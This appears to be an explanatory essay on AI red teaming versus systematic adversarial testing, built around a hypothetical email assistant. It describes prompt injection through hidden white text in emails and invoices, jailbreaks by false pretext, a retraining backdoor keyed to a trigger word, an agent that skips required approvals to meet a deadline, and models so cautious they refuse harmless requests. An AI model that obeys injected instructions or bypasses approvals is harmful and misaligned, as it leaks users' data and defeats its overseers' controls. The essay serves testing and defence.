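# AI Red Teaming and AI Adversarial Testing: Emulating Threat Actors Compared with Systematically Probing Model Behaviour

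## Where the two practices come from and the words they use

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system, with permission, to learn how it fails before somebody hostile does. The name covers two rather different kinds of work, and one hypothetical product can illustrate both.

Suppose a company plans to give its staff an email assistant that reads their incoming mail, drafts replies and can send messages by itself. Before launch, one team collects thousands of hostile inputs: requests for fraudulent letters, emails with hidden commands, and the same tricks in other languages. The team feeds these to the assistant and produces a table of how often it breaks the company's written rules, such as the rule against sending confidential attachments to outside addresses.

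Another team plays a criminal group that wants the payroll file, which sits in a finance clerk's mailbox. The team may go through the assistant or, if its agreement with the company allows, phone the clerk or guess her password. It ends up with an account of how it got the file or where it got stuck, and whether anybody noticed.

The counting exercise is *systematic adversarial testing*, or adversarial testing for short. It is planned, repeatable probing of a model or component with hostile inputs to find and count violations of stated rules. The payroll exercise is *objectives-based red teaming*, in which a team plays a specified attacker and tries to reach a stated goal against a whole system. The longer name is necessary because people in the field use "red teaming" for both.

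### The assistant and its attackers

The assistant is built around a *model*, a trained network that turns inputs into outputs. Here it is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text but can't send anything on its own. The *system* is the model together with everything around it: the standing instructions, the filters, the mailbox accounts, the program that sends the mail, and the clerk who reads the drafts. An *agent* is a system in which a model uses tools to take actions. The assistant became an agent when someone gave it the ability to send mail.

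In the Google paper *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, Fabian and Crisp (2023) warn that an attack that looks fairly benign against a model in isolation can be catastrophic when the model is part of a product with access to sensitive data. For example, a model that writes "forwarding the payroll file now" does no harm by itself, but a program that acts on those words will send the file. Conversely, some attacks that work in a laboratory don't work on any real product.

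*Safeguards* are measures meant to prevent misuse. The assistant has several: the model's refusal to write a fraudulent letter, a filter that blocks outgoing bank details, permissions that limit it to one employee's mailbox, and monitoring that raises an alarm if it sends two hundred messages in a minute.

People often confuse the two best-known attacks on language models. One is the *jailbreak*, an input by which a user gets a model to break its own rules. Suppose an employee asks an assistant for a message that impersonates the company's bank, and the assistant refuses. The employee tries again and falsely says the message is for a fraud-awareness course. If the assistant then writes it, the second request was a jailbreak. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University points out that jailbreaks are instructions in natural language, so anyone with access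 to a chatbot can try them.

In a *prompt injection*, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or of the company that runs it. The user is usually the victim. Fabian and Crisp describe a mail service that asks a language model to sort phishing emails from legitimate ones. A phisher adds a paragraph in white text on a white background, telling the model to classify the email as legitimate. The recipient can't see the paragraph, and the phisher loses nothing if the trick fails. The trick can work because the developer's instructions and the stranger's email reach the model together as text, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. In an attack on the email assistant, someone might hide a paragraph in a supplier's invoice that requests the latest attachment from finance.

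A *threat actor* is a person or group who might attack, and a useful description of one covers goals, resources and habits. The payroll thieves are one threat actor, and a clerk with a grudge is another. A *threat model* describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what they can reach. A threat model for the thieves could record that they want salary and bank details to sell, can write to any employee, can buy their own copy of the assistant to practise on, and have no login.

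An attacker's access largely determines which attacks they can carry out. In another of Fabian and Crisp's examples, a student finds an essay-grading model that the developers forgot to lock down, and retrains it to give the best grade to any essay containing the word "Serendipity". Someone could retrain the email assistant in the same way, to forward every message that contains a chosen word. An engineer at the firm that supplies the model could do this in an afternoon, but the thieves would first have to break into the supplier. A threat model that includes only outsiders without the skill to do that would therefore omit this attack.

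Security specialists describe how an attacker works in terms of *tactics, techniques and procedures* (TTPs), which are the stages of an attack, the methods used and the concrete steps taken. In the payroll case, one tactic is to get data out of the company, one technique is prompt injection by email, and the procedure is to send the false invoice so that it arrives on the morning the clerk prepares the salaries. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes a catalogue of TTPs for ordinary computer attacks and another for attacks on AI systems.

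The *defending team* is the staff who detect and respond to attacks. At the email company, they get the alarm about the two hundred messages and have to decide at seven in the evening whether to switch the assistant off.

### War games and break-ins

Security specialists call the defending team the blue team. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colours red and blue to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game of 1812 in which blue pieces stood for the Prussian forces and red for the enemy. Most accounts start later. Fabian and Crisp, quoting a history by Micah Zenko, trace the term "red team" to simulations in the early 1960s that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed and the Pentagon applied to strategic decisions. They explain the choice of red as the colour of the Soviet Union, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) gives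 the same explanation. Both accounts can be right, since the colours may well have been in use long before the term "red team".

According to *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* (2025), consultants and military men spent weekends at RAND playing games in which they took the role of the Americans or of anyone from the Soviets to a small terrorist cell. They were looking for ways to calm a crisis before it led to nuclear war.

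Such a game is only worth playing if the red side is free to win. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), written by a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, gives an example. In May 1942 the Japanese navy spent four days gaming its planned attack on Midway. The presiding officer, Rear Admiral Ugaki, set aside the umpires' rulings when they went against the Japanese side. When somebody asked what the carrier force would do if enemy carriers appeared on its flank, the answer was vague, and nobody prepared for that possibility, which then occurred in the battle.

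Early teams that attacked computers in this way were called "tiger teams". Slayton (2021), in *What Is a Cyber Warrior?*, describes how US intelligence organisations used them in the late 1960s and early 1970s to test several state-of-the-art computer systems by trying to break in and take control. The teams succeeded every time, which showed that the systems were badly insecure. But after an unbroken run of successes, another break-in teaches the owner little. The owner would learn more from seeing whether anyone notices a break-in and how they respond.

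In Eligible Receiver, a US military exercise held in June 1997, a red team from the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, played hostile North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces, according to the National Security Archive, which has published declassified records of the exercise. The Joint Chiefs of Staff noted in a briefing that all the attacks used commonly available hacker tools and that there was little capability to detect or assess them. At an Air Force exercise the following year, Slayton reports, the red team overwhelmed the defenders and downloaded the air tasking order, the document that assigns aircraft their missions, before it had been transmitted.

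Security red teams in companies inherited this focus on the defenders. Fabian and Crisp describe Google's red team as a group of hackers who imitate particular adversaries, from nation states to lone criminals and malicious insiders, including their motives and choice of tools. The team tests whether the company can detect and respond to an attack, and gives the defending team practice at doing so.

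A *penetration test* is a search for as many technical weaknesses as the testers can find in the time they have, and the defenders usually know that it is under way. The same firms often sell both penetration tests and red team exercises. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) distinguishes the two by tying red teaming to a modelled adversary, with the vulnerabilities mapped "from a threat lens". At the email company, penetration testers might list thirty faults, such as an out-of-date mail server, an administrator's page with the factory password, and a log of the assistant's messages that any employee can open. The team playing the payroll thieves needs only one of those faults, or perhaps none if the clerk will send the file to a convincing caller. The other faults would probably go unreported, so a red team exercise would disappoint a buyer who wanted the full list. The penetration testers,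 however, couldn't say whether anyone would have noticed the thieves. The boundary isn't always this clear, because a penetration test can also have a particular goal.

The military also used "red team" for groups that didn't imitate an enemy. The Defense Science Board counted devil's advocates and independent advisers as red teams. One of the successes it listed was a Navy programme, begun in the early 1970s, that looked for ways to put American missile submarines at risk. Its members reasoned from physics and operational realities and didn't have to think as a Soviet admiral would. This approach is quite close in spirit to adversarial testing, which starts from the weaknesses of the thing under test.

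### From altered photographs to hostile prompts

Adversarial testing grew out of machine-learning research, which does not usually specify the attacker's nationality or motive. The basic finding of that research is the *adversarial example*, an input that somebody has altered so that a model gets it badly wrong. For instance, the model might label a photograph as a cat when any person would recognise a dog.

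One standard attack is the fast gradient sign method. For each pixel of an image, it calculates whether slightly raising or lowering the value would push the model further from the right answer, then shifts the pixel in that direction. Every pixel changes by the same tiny amount, and the result looks like faint noise. Fabian and Crisp imagine a website that compares uploaded photographs with a list of celebrities and puts the matches in a gallery. An attacker adds the right noise to a picture of himself, and the site identifies him as a celebrity.

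The calculation requires access to the model's inner workings, which an outsider seldom has. An attacker can often manage without that access because adversarial examples transfer reasonably well between models. He can create examples using a substitute model and try them on the target until one succeeds.

Researchers in this tradition want to know how often an attack works and against which defences, and they built shared tools to measure this. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals and states might exploit AI, mentions both CleverHans, an open library for work on adversarial examples, and a 2017 competition that pitted attacks against defences. It calls the library a step towards a "distributed open source red teaming effort". The report also defines a red team in the older sense, as people who plan and carry out attacks on an organisation's systems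 and practices, perhaps with a blue team to respond. Both meanings were in use well before the public had heard of chatbots like ChatGPT.

When testers turned to language models, they used hostile prompts instead of altered photographs, and they wrote the early ones by hand. Ganguli and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited crowdworkers to talk models into harmful replies. In the same year Perez and colleagues, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, automated the writing by using one language model to produce test questions for another and a classifier to pick out the offensive answers. Both papers have "red teaming" in the title, though neither study involved breaking into anything or had a defending team to catch the attackers.

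The public encountered the term in this sense in August 2023, when the White House co-hosted a Generative AI Red Team competition at the hacker conference DEF CON. Thousands of attendees signed up to test eight language models. According to CSET, the challenges included getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem and to reveal a fake credit card number. The players did nearly all of this by typing prompts, which CSET says has more in common with stress-testing software than with what security red teams do.

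So "red teaming" now refers to both practices. Some organisations distinguish them, as Google did in 2023, but many do not, and the confusion has spread to official documents. A US federal order, since rescinded, required AI developers to share the results of their "red-team safety tests". CSET warns that a testing requirement without an agreed definition can be interpreted in many ways. Under such a rule, the email company could submit either its table of violations or an account of how five people stole the payroll file, and claim to have complied.

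## Deciding which test a question calls for

The email company has to work out what it wants to know before it hires anybody, or it may pay for the wrong document. It could reasonably start with Google's usage. Fabian and Crisp write that Google generally uses "red teaming" for end-to-end adversarial simulation, in which the team plays an attacker "trying to achieve a specific goal in a specific scenario". Adversarial testing can be "much more atomic", so it suits the separate parts of a complex system. With language models, the term often means looking for prompts that lead to undesirable results. Fabian and Crisp expect the engineers who build an AI product to do enough of this testing themselves, with simulations as a supplement.

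A month later, at the DEF CON 31 conference, *AI red teaming tradecraft*, a talk by Brunner, Fabian and colleagues from Google and its laboratory DeepMind, compared the two practices on a slide. The adversarial tester carries out individual attacks, typically against one safety policy, for example by prompting a model for toxic text. The red team starts from a scenario that specifies who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. The talk's example was a crime group that coordinates its attacks to get past an AI abuse filter.

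In the red team's exercise everything is in scope, and the team assumes that attackers act "rationally and economically", which affects what it tries. Such thieves won't spend a month perfecting a hidden paragraph if a phone call to the clerk would work. A tester who wants to know how often hidden paragraphs work should still try two hundred of them, even if a thief would choose the phone call.

All this is one company's usage and not a standard, and Fabian and Crisp themselves warn that the terminology is still evolving.

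### Five questions to settle first

Google's distinction is easier to apply as a set of questions. The table answers them for the email assistant.

| Question | Systematic adversarial testing | Objectives-based red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| What claim must the test support? | "The assistant sent a confidential attachment outside the company in 12 of 3,000 attempts." | "Criminals without a login could get the payroll file within six weeks, and here is how." |
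| Is there a named attacker? | No. The testers sort their inputs by type of attack and by the rule at stake. | Yes: the payroll thieves, with their goals, resources and habits. |
| What do the testers attack? | The assistant, or a part of it such as the filter on outgoing mail. | The whole system, including the clerk and her mailbox. |
| What ends the test? | Coverage: every planned input has run the planned number of times. | The team has the file, or its time is up. |
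| Are the defenders tested too? | No. The testers may log the alarms, but nobody has to respond to them. | Yes. The exercise shows whether anybody noticed and what they did. |

The claim comes first because it usually determines the other answers. Suppose the product manager wants to know whether last week's update made the assistant more likely to leak attachments. She needs to compare two rates, so the testers must run the same inputs against both versions. A vivid account of a theft wouldn't give her those rates. The finance director wants to know whether criminals could steal the payroll file. He can't learn that from a leak rate of 0.4 per cent, because the thieves need only one success and may never use the assistant.

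Nobody can test whether the assistant is "safe" until somebody rewords the question to be more like these. The wording also matters after the test. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), an account of a workshop on AI testing, points out that a developer who promises to red-team a model for safety is promising to try to measure something, but people often hear a promise that the model will be safe.

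The stopping condition affects how testers spend their time. The team playing the thieves can stop once it has the file. Adversarial testers have to carry on after the first violation because they need to know how many there are. They also need a plan that keeps them from drifting towards easy attacks. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a 2024 survey of the practice, describes testers on a time limit who kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. The number of violations they collected would be weak evidence about the harms they neglected.

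The same survey includes a longer list of questions for planners, such as whether the testers' resources realistically match the adversary's. The list omits whether the exercise tests the defending team, a question a security red team would be unlikely to leave out. A buyer who forgets to ask it may learn only afterwards that the testers worked on a copy of the product that no defenders were monitoring.

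The company may want to know the leak rate and also whether its staff would notice a thief. In that case it usually has two questions and should pay for two tests, adversarial testing for the first and AI red teaming for the second. For products with a model built in, Brunner and colleagues recommend conventional red teaming, AI red teaming and adversarial testing together.

### Rival definitions

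A buyer who asks only for "AI red teaming" could get almost any kind of test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, uses the term broadly. Its *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) defines red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. The cases it collects range from biosecurity experts questioning a chatbot to the automated exercise by Perez and colleagues at DeepMind. The paper's account of that exercise describes adversarial testing as one approach to red teaming. It appeared three months after Fabian and Crisp had separated the two, so the distinction wasn't used consistently even within Google's corporate family.

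The Frontier Model Forum later moved somewhat closer to the security meaning. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* distinguishes red teaming from capability tests by how far the testers simulate a particular threat actor. But it borrows its basic definition of red teaming, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", from US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which has since been rescinded. According to the order, dedicated teams usually did this testing, using adversarial methods. The flaws they might look for included discriminatory outputs and "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", which needn't involve an attacker.

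Microsoft's usage is wider still in one respect, since its red teamers also play benign users who encounter problems by accident. Participants in CSET's workshop generally agreed that AI red teaming involves adversarial methods, but CSET notes in a footnote that some practitioners disagree, because the term now covers safety testing in which nobody emulates an adversary.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines AI red teaming by who does the testing. CISA's *AI Red Teaming* defines the practice as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems" and treats it as part of ordinary software testing and validation. Read literally, this definition would exclude Google's own red team when it attacks Google's products, but would include an outside firm that ran three thousand prompts without considering how an attacker might behave.

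ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, are preparing a technical specification on red teaming that may eventually make practice more consistent. It is numbered 42119-7 and belongs to a series on testing AI. Its scope text (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes technology-agnostic guidance for all types of AI systems, including definitions and methods for planning, carrying out and reporting an assessment. The methods are to follow the existing ISO/IEC 29119 software testing standards where appropriate, which perhaps hints at an approach closer to systematic probing than to emulating a threat actor.

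The ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 project entered the work programme on 15 April 2025. The German standards institute's project page, DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* (2025), assigns it to a joint working group of the committees for AI and for software engineering. In late August 2026 it was still labelled AWI ("approved work item"), an early stage. ISO/IEC nevertheless list it among the "existing standards" behind another draft in the series, on the quality of systems that generate text. A buyer can't yet require a supplier to follow it, because its text isn't finished.

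Definitions of red teaming vary about as much in research papers as in official documents. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examined 104 papers and six exercises, most of them run by companies, and found no agreed definition. In 42 of the papers, people used AI to help produce or judge the attacks, while in 20 they worked by hand. Another 28 described attacks on a particular part or weakness of a model, such as its handling of rare languages, and 14 used a program that kept altering a prompt until the model failed.

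The papers also differed on what an attacker can do. Some assumed an attacker who could only type prompts, and others assumed one who could tamper with the training data. If a paper doesn't specify its attacker, the email company can't tell whether the result applies to the payroll thieves.

The six exercises varied just as much in effort. Crowdworkers and visitors to a live event spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two developers reported testing for six or seven months before release. All six exercises turned up problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. Given this variety, a contract should state the answers to the five questions rather than rely on the term "red team" to convey them.

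### Does testing the model alone count?

Some security specialists think that much of this work shouldn't be called red teaming. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out that a chatbot or an agent consists of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, and that attackers go for the weakest layer. Sinha and colleagues consider emulating attackers the defining feature of red teaming, so a team that attacks only the model or only the ordinary software doesn't emulate an attacker properly. They don't say outright that such teams aren't red teaming, but that follows if emulation defines red teaming.

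The point about the weakest link is convincing for the email assistant. If every employee can open the log of its messages, a thief with a friend in the company doesn't need prompt injection. The point is less convincing when the attacker has only the model to attack. Some developers let anyone download their models, and an attacker can run one on his own computer without the developer's filters or monitoring. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that developers of open models face attackers with full access. Those attackers target only the model, so testing it alone leaves out very little.

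Whether emulation defines red teaming is harder to settle, because there are historical precedents for both answers. Security red teams do emulate adversaries, but the Defense Science Board also counted the Navy's submarine programme as red teaming, although it did not emulate anyone. For a buyer, the dispute over the word matters less than the warning behind it, that a good result for the model is weak evidence about the product.

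Sinha and colleagues support their case with figures from an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on computer security red teams. All the AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, but none reported agreeing the terms of the exercise beforehand, scanning, analysing vulnerabilities or attacking ordinary software. The security papers covered the stages of an exercise better, but none reported an attack on an AI component.

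These figures show that the two groups have written about separate things, which fits the authors' complaint that the groups have separate conferences and tools. The figures are weaker evidence that nobody tests whole systems. A paper that attacks no AI component is unlikely to be classed as an AI paper, so the perfect score there is close to automatic. A researcher who attacks a model on her own computer has no client with whom to agree terms, and companies publish only part of what they do.

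Sinha and colleagues want the two groups to merge, with AI red teaming as a specialised branch of security red teaming. They also describe the opposing view, that AI is fundamentally different from other software and each needs testing for its own problems. Its supporters want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate reward schemes with different rules. They worry that adopting the habits of computer security would impose the wrong structure on a field still changing fast.

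Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest path whatever the software is, and that dangerous faults can arise from the interaction of parts that are each safe. This is a good reason to test the whole system, but a weaker reason to think that security specialists already know how. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that AI models fail in ways people don't predict, that it is often hard to find out why, and that many well-known weaknesses have no fix. They point out that security specialists have dealt with unfixable faults before, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. But the opposing view is strongest on harms that don't involve a break-in, such as a chatbot that worsens a user's mental health. For these harms, even Sinha and colleagues advise security teams to consult psychologists.

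Majumdar and colleagues also complain that testers focus on models and neglect systems, but they use "system" more broadly. They divide red teaming into a micro level, which probes the model for its limits and unexpected behaviour, and a macro level, which covers the system's whole life, from first idea to retirement. At the first stage, a macro-level team might ask whether the email company needs an AI assistant at all. At the last stage, it might ask what happens to the old logs and whether staff who are used to the assistant will cope without it.

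None of those questions involves a thief. Majumdar and colleagues see red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking and are wary of treating it as a contest to break things. Their macro level therefore differs from objectives-based red teaming, although both deal with whole systems. If the finance director wants to know about the thieves, a macro-level review might give him a long and sensible list of doubts about the project without anyone trying to take the file. Majumdar and colleagues also concede that computer security methods may not transfer well, because AI systems behave probabilistically and are entangled with the people around them.

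### Some hard cases

Suppose a developer offers a reward for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past all of a model's safeguards whatever the forbidden topic. This contest is adversarial testing, although it resembles objectives-based red teaming in ending when somebody reaches a goal. The entrants attack the model and its filters without emulating a particular threat actor, and nobody on the developer's staff has to catch them. The testing is also rather unsystematic, because the entrants choose their own attacks. A successful entry shows that a universal jailbreak exists. If nobody succeeds, the developer learns something about how hard one is to find but can't conclude that none exists.

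An automated attacker is closer to the border between red teaming and adversarial testing. One example is a program that emails the assistant to get it to forward an attachment, and learns from its successes. The program has a goal and a definite position as an outsider whose text the assistant reads, and it changes its approach in response to what the assistant does. But it can't phone the clerk, and it can send a hundred thousand emails, whereas a real thief would worry about being noticed. The result is an attack success rate against one component, so this is adversarial testing too.

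The same program could be used in an objectives-based exercise. The team playing the thieves could buy a copy of the assistant, run the program against it for a week, and send only the best email to the finance department. That is how the thieves might use the program, and the defending team would have a fair chance to spot the email.

Biologists probing whether a model can help with weapons may need a different kind of test. The Frontier Model Forum's 2023 collection describes how Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months with leading biosecurity experts. Together they first defined the most important threats, the obstacles an attacker would have to overcome, and tasks to test whether a model could help. Anthropic taught the experts to jailbreak its models and gave them an interface without the monitoring on its public products. The experts found that the models of the time could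 sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, though not often in most of the areas they studied.

The exercise had a threat model, but the experts weren't playing the attacker. A leading biologist can recognise a correct answer, which a malicious beginner often couldn't, and with the monitoring removed, the exercise couldn't show whether anyone would have caught that beginner. The experts' work was closer to *capability elicitation*, which means finding out what a model can do. CSET notes that people often use that term and "red teaming" interchangeably.

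Neither approach tests whether the model would help someone do what they otherwise couldn't. The Forum's taxonomy describes an *uplift study* for this purpose. One group gets the model and another gets only a web search, both attempt steps from a risky laboratory procedure, and the researchers compare how far they get. The comparison matters because a frightening answer from the model adds little danger if the web-search group can quickly find the same information.

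Benign users can run into failures that no attacker would bother to cause. For example, a clerk might ask an assistant to send the salary figures to Anna, and it might pick an Anna at a supplier when the clerk means Anna in finance. Safeguards can cause such failures too. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* cites research on models so cautious that they refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke. Looking for these failures counts as red teaming in Microsoft's usage but not in Google's, which requires someone to simulate an attacker. It also isn't adversarial testing in the strict sense, because the inputs aren't hostile.

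The company still has to look for failures on ordinary requests, and much of the method carries over. The testers can write ordinary requests, run them many times and count broken rules in the same way. They should report this count separately, because if 2 in 1,000 ordinary requests and 40 in 1,000 hostile ones send a file to the wrong person, an average of the two rates is accurate for neither kind of request. CSET also suggests a controlled release to a small group of users, who will make requests that the testers wouldn't have thought of.

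In the last case, the model misbehaves even though there is no attacker and the user has done nothing unusual. Suppose the company tells the assistant to clear a backlog by six o'clock and to get approval before sending anything outside the company. The approvals are slow, so the assistant finds a way to send the messages without them. Brunner and colleagues place a model that departs from its developer's or user's intentions on a separate level from attacks by users and by third parties. Sinha and colleagues observe that the software itself becomes the adversary in such cases, and compare it to an insider threat, the danger from an organisation's own staff.

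Both approaches can help here, but with different questions. Testers can measure how often the assistant skips approval by giving it five hundred such tasks with varied deadlines and difficulty. This resembles adversarial testing, although the pressure comes from the situation rather than from a hostile input. To find out whether the company would notice, a red team can take the assistant's place, with the same permissions, and try to get the payroll file out past the monitoring as a disloyal assistant might. This is objectives-based red teaming with the model as the threat actor. It can show that the defences would fail against such an assistant, but it provides no evidence about whether the real one would try.

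### Where the difference is one of degree

Several of the five answers lie on a scale. The attacker can be defined broadly as "someone outside the company", more narrowly as "a criminal who can write convincing English", or as a particular gang with known tools and habits. The target can be the model alone, the model with its filters, the assistant with its mailboxes, or the whole company with its staff. The Forum's taxonomy accordingly treats simulation of a threat actor as a matter of degree.

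Microsoft's early work on Bing Chat, a search assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4, falls between emulating an attacker and systematically probing a model. According to the Forum, more than twenty specialists first did open-ended probing of the bare model. More than fifty then attacked the application with its safeguards in place, in weekly rounds focused on particular features and risks. They were testing much more than a model, but they had no single attacker to emulate and no specific target, such as a payroll file, to steal. The examples they found became the starting point for larger sets used for measurement.

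A company can often move its test along these scales without much extra work. The adversarial testers could drop every input that an outsider couldn't send, or run their inputs against the complete assistant instead of the bare model. Either change would make the count more relevant to the threat from the thieves.

Compromise is harder when the exercise tests the defending team. The testers then have to try to avoid detection, and sending three thousand hostile emails in an afternoon would give them away. Sending only the three best would test the defenders realistically, but three attempts are far too few for a useful leak rate.

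## Building and running a systematic adversarial test

Before the first run, testers have to decide what counts as a leak, which attacks to try and how to judge the results. Each choice can raise or lower the leak rate several-fold even if the assistant stays the same, so a large number of attempts isn't enough to make the rate useful.

Google's developer guide, *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, describes one version of the procedure. Developers decide what to test, find or write the test data, run it through the model, label the outputs, then report the results and fix the problems. The guide doesn't cover how many times to repeat an input or how far to trust the resulting rate, and a buyer can easily get both wrong.

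### From a written policy to a list of attacks

The procedure starts with the product's policy, which is usually too vague to test. Suppose the email company forbids its assistant to "share confidential information inappropriately". Two careful people could read the same hundred emails and disagree about twenty of them. The testers need a checkable violation, such as "the assistant sends an attachment marked confidential to an address outside the company, and the user hasn't approved that recipient". Anyone with the mail log and the conversation can check each part of this definition.

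The rewording forces some decisions that whoever wrote the policy probably avoided, such as whether an unsent draft counts, or whether copying the attachment's contents into the message does. The company can decide either way, but it should decide before it sees any results, when nobody knows which answer gives the lower number. Suppose it ends up with ten forbidden outcomes, including the leaked attachment, a colleague's salary revealed to another employee, and a payment approved in the clerk's name.

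Next the testers list the product's common and unusual uses and the forms an attack could take. They settle on four contexts: summarising unread mail, answering a supplier, filing invoices and arranging meetings. A test needs both of the query types that Google distinguishes. Explicitly adversarial queries contain forbidden material or try to trick the model, while implicitly adversarial ones look innocent but touch on sensitive matters such as health or finance.

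The testers choose six attack forms: a blunt request from the user, a request with a false pretext, a request built up over several messages, hidden text in an email, hidden text in an attached document, and an instruction in a language other than English. The gradual request matters because a model may refuse something at first but comply after the user slowly changes the context. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic similarly argued, in a paper of 13 November 2026, that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations.

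Ten outcomes, six attack forms and four contexts make 240 combinations, or cells. If the testers write one input for each cell and run it 25 times, they get 6,000 runs.

The mix of these inputs should differ from that of the company's ordinary mail. An ordinary evaluation uses data that mirrors what the product will meet, but Google advises adversarial testers to select data likely to produce bad output. A violation rate of 0.5 per cent on such a set therefore doesn't mean that one in two hundred real emails will cause a leak, and a different set of attacks would give a different rate.

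To fill the cells, developers can take a baseline from existing test sets and then write their own examples. Google suggests writing a "seed" set by hand, with dozens of examples per category, which software can then expand. The seeds should look like real inputs, and subtle ones are more useful because existing filters will probably catch crude ones. The testers then check that the expanded set varies in length, vocabulary, phrasing and topic, because fifty false invoices that differ only in the supplier's name test only one attack.

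*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) generated a separate instruction for each conversation to stop human testers from returning to the same few attacks. Each instruction specified a rule to break, how aggressive to be and what kind of use to imitate, and required the tester to commit to a topic in advance. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, it also specified a demographic group to target. Using these instructions, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. These conversations covered the intended risks more evenly than those from two earlier exercises.

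But even if testers cover a plan evenly, the plan may be the wrong one. Weidinger and colleagues also looked at 3,165 conversations in which real users had flagged a chatbot's behaviour as undesirable. Of these, 954 were classified under advice and recommendations, and 426 under image analysis and software. In a somewhat larger sample of the testers' conversations, 52 fell under the first topic and none under the second. The testers were following instructions about particular rules, so the difference isn't their fault, but it suggests that the email company should read its complaints log before it settles on ten outcomes.

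### Running the test and grading the results

The testers fix the model version and record every setting that could affect the result, including the standing instructions, filters, tools and mailbox permissions. Anthropic, for example, found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions from its chat website than with no standing instructions. If the supplier updates the model during the test, the testers should start again or report the results from before and after the update separately.

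Each run also needs a fresh copy of the mailbox. Otherwise, a file the assistant leaked in one run will still be in the "sent" folder during the next, where it could make a new request look routine.

Testers need to repeat each attack because a language model's output usually involves some chance, so an attack that fails once may succeed on the next try. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden outcome under a stated way of counting attempts. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) warns that the rate from one session may not be reproducible, and recommends a series of runs to get a rough benchmark. It adds that the rate can mislead if the inputs are unrelated to the product's business, such as questions to a banking chatbot about subjects other than banking.

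Repeating an input 25 times shows how consistently the assistant handles that one email, but not how it would handle the same trick worded differently. With the same 25 runs, the company could test five wordings five times each. It would learn less about each wording but probably more about the trick, so this is usually the better choice.

Every output then goes to a *grader*, the person or program that decides whether it counts as a violation. A short program can search the mail log for a confidential attachment sent to an outside address. More loosely defined violations need a model or a person to judge them. Google recommends using automatic classifiers and having human raters correct the uncertain labels, and cautions that classifiers may be inaccurate on concepts such as hate speech.

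Human raters also disagree. In the STAR study, two raters scored each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their scores. If the scores differed by two points or more, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then added a third judgement. The researchers kept all three judgements. They also chose raters who knew the subject, such as medical professionals for the medical rules. At the email company, someone from finance is more likely than a contractor to recognise that a harmless-looking spreadsheet reveals salaries.

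The grader needs checking because even a small error rate can distort the results when violations are rare. Suppose the assistant broke a rule in 30 of the 6,000 runs, and the grader is right 99 per cent of the time. It catches all 30 violations but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 5,970 clean runs, which adds about 60 false alarms. The company would see about 90 reported violations, a rate of 1.5 per cent, which is three times the true rate.

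One remedy is to calculate the true rate as (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*), where *q* is the share of runs flagged, *f* the share of clean runs wrongly flagged and *s* the share of real violations caught. With the figures above, this gives 0.5 per cent again. But if *f* is actually 1.3 per cent, the same 90 flags imply a true rate of only 0.2 per cent. Estimating *f* to within 0.3 percentage points would require grading about 4,200 clean runs by hand, which is much more work than reading the 90 flagged ones.

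### What 30 violations in 6,000 runs can mean

After removing the false alarms, the company has 30 violations in 6,000 runs, an average of 0.5 per cent. This average can hide large differences between cells. Suppose 24 of the violations come from a single cell, in which hidden text in an attached document gets the assistant to leak a confidential file while it is filing invoices. The company ran that input 25 times, so the attack worked 96 per cent of the time. The other 239 cells produced six violations in 5,975 runs, or 0.1 per cent.

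The report should therefore break the results down by outcome, attack form and context, and list the worst combinations separately. Google also recommends including examples of problematic outputs. An example would be particularly useful here because the engineers could start on the invoice problem the same day.

The standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the average violation rate (30 in 6,000 runs) is about 0.35 to 0.7 per cent, which is misleadingly narrow. The formula assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help you predict another. But anybody who had seen the invoice attack work three times could have predicted that it would work again. Most of the runs are repeats, so the evidence about attacks in general comes from only 240 inputs.

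To see how much the average depends on that one cell, the testers can draw 240 cells at random from the original 240, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the average many times. In about 37 per cent of draws the weak cell doesn't appear, and the average is around 0.1 per cent. When it appears twice, the average is about 0.9 per cent. If the other six violations come from six different cells, the 6,000 runs estimate the average about as precisely as 310 independent runs would.

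This matters because attackers write their own emails. If the company cared only about these exact 240 inputs, in equal proportions, the textbook interval would be too wide, since nearly every cell gives the same result each time.

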